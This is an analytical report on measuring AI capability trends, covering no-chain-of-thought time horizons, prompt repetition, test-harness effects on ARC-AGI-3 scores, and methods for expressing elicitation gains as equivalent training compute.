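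Some outside estimates of training compute cannot be used to locate a threshold. Stanford HAI takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from the hardware a developer used or from the model's size and training text. When Epoch AI has neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores, so plotting benchmark scores against those estimates would be circular.

Comparisons of closed models usually put release dates rather than training compute on the horizontal axis. A developer may change the compute, the training text and the later training at once between releases, so a rise in accuracy can't be credited to any one of them. Dates also don't give the width of the rise in orders of magnitude of compute. If 80% of the rise happens in two years, the width is one order of magnitude if training compute grew 3.2-fold a year, and two if it grew tenfold. Two methods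 can still be compared on one model, because its compute is the same in both tests even if nobody outside the company knows it.

### How long a task a model can do without writing steps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured what models can do without chain of thought ("no-CoT"). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and some safety-related questions. They adapted prompts to each benchmark and restricted the output format to prevent the models from writing out their reasoning. The work extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper.

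They expressed the results as a 50% time horizon, a measure they took from Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time a person needs for the question. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets the steepness and h is the horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 3 minutes and b = 1, a model gets 75% of one-minute questions right, 50% of three-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions. The horizon measures the difficulty of the questions. The model itself may answer in a second.

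A horizon has no built-in ceiling, unlike a score on a fixed test such as GSM8K, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. However, a suite with too few long tasks will measure it badly.

Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. They gave o3-mini eight attempts and counted the tokens in the shortest successful one.

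| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 without written steps | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 | 167–691 |
| Reasoning tokens of o3-mini | about 1,500 tokens | 437 | 341–571 |

The interval for tokens is narrower partly because the calculation includes uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts. When the researchers split the questions by domain, the doubling time for human time ranged from 246 to 387 days. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they dropped any single model.

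Measured human times were available for some benchmarks. The researchers ran small trials for others and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest from examples. If Claude's estimates were all twice as long as the true times, every horizon that depends on them would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. Restricting the analysis to measured times gave roughly the same trend, which makes a large error of that kind less likely.

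### The faster trend with reasoning

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for models that could write out their reasoning, about half the 373 days found without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning, with less from what a model can do in a single pass.

The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of results differ in more than method. Kwa and colleagues used software tasks in which a model acts over many steps, whereas the 43 benchmarks include many questions with a one-token answer. The human times also come from different sources. Developers may also have improved their models faster on software than on other tasks, which would shorten the doubling time on software tasks with or without written reasoning. Running the same models on the same questions with and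 without written reasoning would separate its effect from these other differences.

The statistical evidence for a difference is also weaker than it appears from the two headline numbers, because the 95% interval for the trend without reasoning (167 to 691 days) includes 182 days. All the domain estimates are longer than 182 days, which gives some support for a real difference. The token result adds little evidence, because a doubling in tokens need not correspond to a doubling in human time.

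If both doubling times are right and comparable, the ratio of the horizon with written reasoning to the horizon without it doubles about every 355 days. That would count against the view that written steps only bring out what a model could already do in one pass.

The doubling times also affect how long a transition lasts. For a task of fixed length, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon grows by a factor of 81^(1/b), which is 6.3 doublings when b = 1. This takes 6.5 years at 373 days per doubling (without reasoning) and 3.2 years at 182 days (with reasoning). A steeper curve shortens both times, but if b is the same with and without reasoning, the transition lasts about twice as long without it. Converting these times to orders of magnitude of compute would require figures that developers withhold.

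The horizon without reasoning is probably an underestimate for the newest models. Ward and colleagues point out that being forced to give a short answer may be unfamiliar to a model trained to reason first. GPT-2 had no such training. If this handicap has grown over time, the true doubling time without written steps is shorter than 373 days and the gap between the trends is smaller. The suite also contains some factual recall questions, which may need hardly any reasoning to answer correctly.

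### Repeating the question

A model that answers at once may do better if the evaluator pastes the prompt in twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) explains that this might work because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question. Repetition thus gets round the left-to-right limitation that GPT-3's developers suspected when their model failed at Word in Context.

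The researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of these and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

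Two results support this explanation. Gains were larger when the options came before the question, since a model given only one copy of the prompt then has to process the options without the question as context. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gain.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the task. Leviathan and colleagues designed one test, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, to show the technique at its best. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on this test from 21.3% to 97.3%, so testing without repetition would have suggested that the model could barely do the task.

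A model processes both copies of the input in parallel before it writes anything, so repetition doesn't add the serial computation that written steps provide. The gain must come from better use of a single pass, which makes repetition a cleaner case of elicitation than chain of thought.

Most of the benefit disappeared once the models could think step by step. Across 28 tests, there were 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 results with no clear difference. The researchers had expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. The two methods therefore overlap, so adding their separate gains would overstate their combined effect.

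It is less clear whether a model has to reach some scale before repetition helps. All seven models gained, including smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so any threshold must lie below the range they cover. Earlier results were mixed. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy peaked when the question appeared two or three times, then declined with further repetition. Unlike the 2025 study, it also found gains alongside written reasoning. OpenAI's davinci-003 went from 55.7% to 58.7% on GSM8K when the prompt already asked for a plan. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found gains of up to 6% for some models but no significant improvement overall. That study repeated only the question, not its context, so the difference could come from either the form of the prompt or the models.

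### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

By 2026, the software around a model could matter as much as the wording of a prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. The score depends on how efficiently the model uses its moves compared with people, not just on the share of games it wins. A program called a test harness shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back.

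In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to memory. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses the history of long conversations, a process called compaction, so the model can keep using earlier work.

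The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since Astra got 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". Comparing the harnesses at equal effort gives this picture, in percentages and percentage points:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
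| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort makes a difference of up to 45 points under the Standard harness and only about 3 under the Provider Adapter. Someone who used only the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters for these games, and someone who used only the Standard harness would conclude the opposite. (The Standard column also has an oddity. Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.)

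The bottom row is hard to explain by preserved reasoning alone. The adapter still added 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the history of the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier. The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

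OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also showed a gain from changing the harness. The change closed 29% of the distance to a perfect score for Sol and 96% for Astra at maximum effort. These percentages are only a rough guide because the games and software differed somewhat between the two comparisons, but they suggest that the newer model could benefit much more from the same kind of help.

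The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The adapter score is more relevant to a forecaster asking when an ability first becomes available to users, but the forecaster needs to compare it with adapter scores for earlier models.

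### Score histories that mix methods

Such comparisons often mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. The gap between the two scores is 92.1 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the gap is 54.9 points, so about 40% of the apparent progress comes from the change of harness.

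In an older example, Google launched Gemini Ultra in 2023 with a reported MMLU score of 90.0%, displayed next to 86.4% for GPT-4, and noted that evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five solved examples, while Gemini's came from a method Google calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought. In this method, the model writes 32 chains of thought, and if enough of them reach the same answer, the evaluator uses that answer. Otherwise the evaluator uses the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. Google used validation questions to set the required level of agreement separately for each model.

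The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, contains the figures for a fairer comparison:

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Gemini's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, GPT-4's score as previously reported | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Most likely answer without reasoning, Google's tests | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought only | 85.0 | about 87.3 | about −2.3 |
| 32 chains with uncertainty routing | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |

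GPT-4 leads in three rows, although the models are nearly level in one of them. Gemini Ultra leads only with the routed method, which is also the only one that takes its 2023 score above 89.8%, the benchmark's estimate of human expert performance. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) also argues that Google's comparison was not controlled.

Independent evaluators change their methods too. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) tested models on MMLU-Pro with chain of thought and no solved examples. A chart that joined those scores to older direct-answer scores would have a break where the method changed, even if the same organisation had produced both sets.

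The effect of such a break on a trend is easy to calculate. Suppose that scores rise by 5 points a year under either of two methods, and that the newer method is worth 12 points at every date. An evaluator tests models for four years and changes method halfway. From the first model to the last, the score rises by 20 + 12 = 32 points, or 8 points a year. A straight line fitted to all the scores is steeper still. For many evenly spaced releases over T years, a method worth g points that comes in after a fraction f of the period adds

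6 × f × (1 − f) × g / T

to the fitted slope. Here that is 4.5 points a year, which gives a trend of 9.5, nearly double the true rate under either method.

The same happens with time horizons, where the method multiplies the horizon and so adds doublings. If horizons double once a year under either method, but testing switches to a method worth two extra doublings halfway through a four-year period, the fitted trend is 1.75 doublings a year. The doubling time then appears to be about seven months instead of twelve. Switching from the stronger method to the weaker one would hide progress.

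This differs from the kink in a curve of best scores, which appears where two methods score equally. If an evaluator switches methods at any other point, the curve jumps and its slope may also change.

For reasoning, the switch was partly a change in the models themselves. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord dates a new trend to late 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models for longer and better chains of thought. He attributes most of the recent gains to extra computation at answer time. A series of scores "with reasoning" that crosses this date compares older models, which were prompted to write steps, with newer ones trained to do it at length.

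Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes Ord's account, arguing that a gain should count as coming from extra answer-time computation only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an older model does a $100 job for $1 and a newer one does an $800 job for $8. The newer model uses more computation, but both cost 1% of the human price, so on this view the gain comes from improvement in the model. The disagreement affects how much of the faster trend with reasoning an evaluator should attribute to the method rather than to the model.

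Evaluators can keep scores comparable after a change of method if they test some models both ways, as ARC Prize now plans to do by publishing both harnesses with labels. A single correction calculated from those models may not fit all the older scores, because a change of method can affect models differently. In the Gemini figures, uncertainty routing added 5 points to Gemini Ultra's score with 32 chains and nothing to GPT-4's, so a correction based on either model would have been wrong for the other. Evaluators therefore need to retest the older models under the new method while those models are still available.

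## Converting a method's gain into training compute

ARC-AGI-3, MMLU and GSM8K scores are on different scales, so the benefit of a method on one can't be compared directly with its benefit on another. Training compute offers a common unit. Davidson and his co-authors converted published results for prompting, fine-tuning and other techniques into compute-equivalent gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Their calculation has four steps:

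1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 30% with the method, and a model without it needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP to score 30%, the gain is 5. Ideally, the developer divides compute between parameters and training text most efficiently, so that both figures are the smallest amounts of compute that give a score of 30%.

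### Estimates for examples, written steps and instruction tuning

The table gives the estimates that bear on elicitation. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after training on human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human ratings.

| Method | Test | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE | above 26 | above 1.4 |
| Few-shot prompting | PhysicalQA, CoQA | about 2 | 0.3 |
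| Chain of thought | Many benchmarks | above 9 | above 0.95 |
| Chain of thought | Joining last letters | above 67 | above 1.8 |
| InstructGPT | Following instructions | above 3,900 | above 3.6 |
| InstructGPT | TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests | above 130 | above 2.1 |
| InstructGPT | Many other language tests | none | 0 |

These gains are measured only in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain of thought takes up to ten times as much compute per answer, whereas InstructGPT's extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining and left the compute per answer unchanged.

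The SuperGLUE figure comes from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored higher with examples than the 175-billion-parameter model did without them. But the larger model scored zero on one of the tasks, Word in Context, which lowered its average by about 6 points and made it much easier to beat.

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two gains. Training on demonstrations helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a 130-fold increase. Multiplying the gains assumes that the first still holds in much larger models. An untuned model 3,900 times the size of the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) would have about 5 trillion parameters, far more than any GPT-3 model. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains usually fall short of the product. They also call this measure too optimistic, because the training optimised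 the same human preferences that the test measured.

### Lower bounds from other people's results

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from existing results and ran no new experiments. In each paper, they looked for a smaller model with the method that beat a larger one without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. The true gain must be at least that ratio, but it may be much higher. The range of available models limits the ratio. PaLM's largest model has 67 times as many parameters as its smallest, so 67 is the highest lower bound that PaLM could give for any method.

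They usually kept the pair with the highest ratio when several pairs of models qualified. They also warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make a new method look better. So even a lower bound for one pair of models can overstate the typical gain.

A gain is also hard to interpret if the baseline barely improves with scale. Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text. A straight line fitted to PaLM's scores against log compute implies that this fine-tuning was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute on the MATH benchmark, and 1.2 million times with majority voting, which takes the most common of many sampled answers. On GSM8K, the figures were 5 and 6 times. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

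They also estimated the gain from chain of thought using a 52-billion-parameter and a 175-billion-parameter model from Lanham and colleagues (2023). On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 2, or 0.08 to 0.30 orders of magnitude. These tests involved less mathematics than the 2022 ones, and the models were probably trained on more text for their size than the largest PaLM, whose shortage of training text inflates the PaLM estimates. The gain of 0.05 on the eighth benchmark, AQuA, is meaningless because the larger model did worse there than the smaller one without chain of thought. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards and matched the improved score to a smaller model.

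Each estimate applies to one scale. If the gain changes with scale, the estimate also depends on whether the researcher starts from a model with the method or one without it. In case (b) of the theory, a model at 10^23 FLOP with the method matches one at 10^23.5 FLOP without it, a gain of a factor of 3.2. A model at 10^23 FLOP without the method matches one at 10^22.75 FLOP with it, a gain of only a factor of 1.8. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions of the gain as valid and use the first.

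### Testing whether the gain is constant

Wei and colleagues published PaLM scores that allow a rough test at two sizes. For each score with written steps, the table gives the PaLM model that would score the same with direct answers, estimated by interpolating linearly in log compute between neighbouring models. All PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to parameters. SVAMP and ASDiv are collections of word problems, and Date Understanding asks the model to work out dates.

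| Test | Gain at 8 billion parameters | Gain at 62 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | below 1 | above 8.7 |
| MAWPS | 1.3 | above 8.7 |
| MultiArith (part of MAWPS) | 13 | above 8.7 |
| ASDiv | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| SVAMP | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Date Understanding | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| StrategyQA | below 1 | 2.9 |
| Sports Understanding | 17 | above 8.7 |

Chain of thought raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on all of these tests, so the equivalent gain in training compute is a factor greater than 1. We can't tell how much greater because there is no larger PaLM to compare it with.

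The gain from chain of thought on GSM8K doesn't appear to be constant across model sizes. With chain of thought, the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it, which is 8.7 times as large. The same 8.7-fold gain would have raised the 8-billion-parameter model to about 10%, but it scored 4.1%, which was 0.8 percentage points lower than without chain of thought. That drop is about 11 of 1,319 questions and could be chance, but the shortfall from 10% is much larger.

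The gain also rose with size on MAWPS, ASDiv, Date Understanding and StrategyQA. On MultiArith and Sports Understanding, it was already above 10 at 8 billion parameters, so a constant gain would fit those results. On SVAMP, there was almost no gain at either size.

When a method's gain grows with training compute, accuracy rises more steeply. With direct answers, PaLM's GSM8K accuracy rose from 4.9% to 17.9% over 1.83 orders of magnitude of compute. With chain of thought, it rose from 4.1% to 29.9%, a range that contains the first, over 0.89 orders of magnitude. Between 4.9% and 17.9%, the chain-of-thought curve is therefore more than twice as steep on average.

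This doesn't show that the transition is narrower. Written steps multiplied accuracy by 3.1 at 62 billion parameters and by 3.2 at 540 billion, and a higher ceiling with an unchanged width, as in case (c), would also multiply accuracy by a similar factor at both sizes. The same factor would give the smallest model about 15% accuracy, so only that model's result is evidence against a raised ceiling, and small models often failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read.

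With only three sizes, the size of the gain is just as uncertain. Three ways of extending the direct-answer curve beyond the largest PaLM give very different results:

| Assumed GSM8K curve for direct answers | Gain at 62 billion | Gain at 540 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | above 8.7 | above 1 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | about 60 | about 190 |
| Straight line in log compute | about 500 | about 350,000 |
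| Any curve with a ceiling below 29% | undefined | undefined |

Davidson and colleagues fall back on the straight line when they have scores at three or more scales. The line explains 98% of the variation in the three direct scores, so a good fit does not rule out an absurd gain.

### Predicting the benefit from smaller models

A single model family rarely has enough sizes to settle such questions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled standard benchmark scores from 77 base models in 21 families. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. These account for about 97% of the variation. The first roughly measures general ability, and within each family it rises almost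 linearly with log compute.

They then fitted a separate S-curve for each method:

A = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here A is accuracy, σ is the logistic function, S₁ to S₃ are the model's three ability numbers, h is the ceiling, and the β weights and α are fitted. To put the result on a compute axis, they calculated how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match each model's ability.

Within one family, the expression inside σ is a straight line in x = log₁₀ C, say w₀x + b₀ for direct answers and w₁x + b₁ for written steps. If both curves have the same ceiling, the gain is

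s(x) = [(w₁ − w₀)x + b₁ − b₀] / w₀

and it changes by w₁/w₀ − 1 for each order of magnitude of compute. The widths are 4.39/w₀ and 4.39/w₁. If written steps double the slope, the gain grows by one order of magnitude for each order of added compute and the width halves. Fitting each method separately therefore lets the data decide whether the width changes, which the formula of Montgomery and colleagues rules out.

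Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with direct answers, with chain of thought, and with self-consistency, a majority vote over five sampled chains. They fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks that define ability so that a model's GSM8K score wasn't used to predict itself.

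The predictions for all three methods were fairly accurate, and better than predictions from training compute or model size alone. The advantage of chain of thought over direct answers grew more with scale than the further advantage from adding self-consistency. When the researchers later checked their published predictions against newly released models, the predictions were reasonable overall but "a bit off" for direct answers. Any error in the direct-answer curve also causes an error in the estimated gain.

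In compute, the predictions reached far. The largest model with a known figure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, used 75 times the compute of the cutoff. They reached less far in ability, because the fitting set included small models that did much better than Llama-2 for their compute. Phi-2, for example, scored 57.9% on MMLU with about a quarter of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which scored 43.8%. (The compute figure for Phi leaves out the cost of generating its synthetic training text.)

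The fits also constrained the ceiling to between 80% and 100%. If direct answers on GSM8K actually level off at 30% or 50%, the fitted curve would show a slow climb towards a high ceiling and overstate the width. Good predictions for the next few models don't rule this out, since the two curves look alike well below either ceiling.

The benefit also depended on the training text. When the researchers converted the fitted curves into each family's own training compute, most families benefited similarly from chain of thought. The exceptions were Phi and DeepSeek-Coder (the latter trained mainly on code), which began to gain at lower compute and then improved more slowly. A gain measured in one family may therefore not apply to another, even with the same prompt and benchmark.

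### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a later paper on pretraining, treats the gain as a function of scale. It defines f(C) such that a new training algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f grows with C, researchers who test the same new algorithm on larger models each year will measure a larger gain each year. The paper is about training algorithms, but the same would happen with a prompt whose benefit grows with scale.

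Kurtulush's 2026 scores for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K give a newer lower bound for elicitation methods. The 7-billion-parameter model with written steps easily beat the 32-billion-parameter model without them. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the gain at 7 billion parameters is equivalent to more than about 4.6 times the training compute. As with PaLM, the scores give no upper bound on the larger model's gain.

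*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold a year, or by about 0.48 orders of magnitude. The estimate covers tool use, synthetic data and software around the model as well as prompting. It is a weak guide to how far any one threshold has moved, because it averages over very different tasks and nearly all the enhancements in the wider evidence date from 2022 and 2023.

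A gain can also shrink with model size or turn into a loss. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares the scores of base models and their versions after reinforcement learning when both get the same number of attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model was ahead in 36 of 42 combinations on one of the paper's measures. The largest base models led at almost every number of attempts, while the smallest were behind with few attempts and caught up with more. The paper reports differences in score rather than compute, but where the base model leads, the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning must be below 1.

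### Gains compared with widths

How much a gain raises accuracy depends on the width of the transition. On a logistic curve, a constant gain of half the width moves a model from 10% of the climb to the midpoint. A gain of a thirtieth of the width hardly changes the score.

The table compares some gains with the estimated widths for the method without the improvement. The GSM8K range comes from logistic curves through the PaLM scores, with ceilings from 30% to 100%. The MMLU estimate uses the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models (43.8% and 69.8%), with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 90% to 100%.

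| Test | Method | Gain (orders of magnitude) | Width without it (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, GPT-3 | One example | 0.4–1.0 | above 1.1 |
| GSM8K, PaLM 62B | Chain of thought | above 0.94 | 4.0–5.6 |
| MMLU, 52-billion-parameter model | Chain of thought | 0.08 | 2.6–3.0 |
| MMLU, older base models | Fine-tuning on 64,000 questions | 1.4 | 2.6–3.0 |

The widths are rough because none of these series covers a whole transition. Still, the small MMLU gain from chain of thought is close to direct measurements. Llama-2's MMLU score rises 26 points per order of magnitude of training compute, so 0.08 orders of magnitude corresponds to about 2 points. Kurtulush found gains of 2.4 to 4.6 points in newer models.

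Fine-tuning shifts the MMLU onset by about half the width, but the gain can't be the same along the whole curve. On the Llama-2 curve with a ceiling of 100%, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP would score about 32% without fine-tuning. A constant gain of 1.4 orders of magnitude in compute would raise this to about 60%, but the rough slope estimated earlier for fine-tuned models, 14 points per order of magnitude, gives only about 45%.
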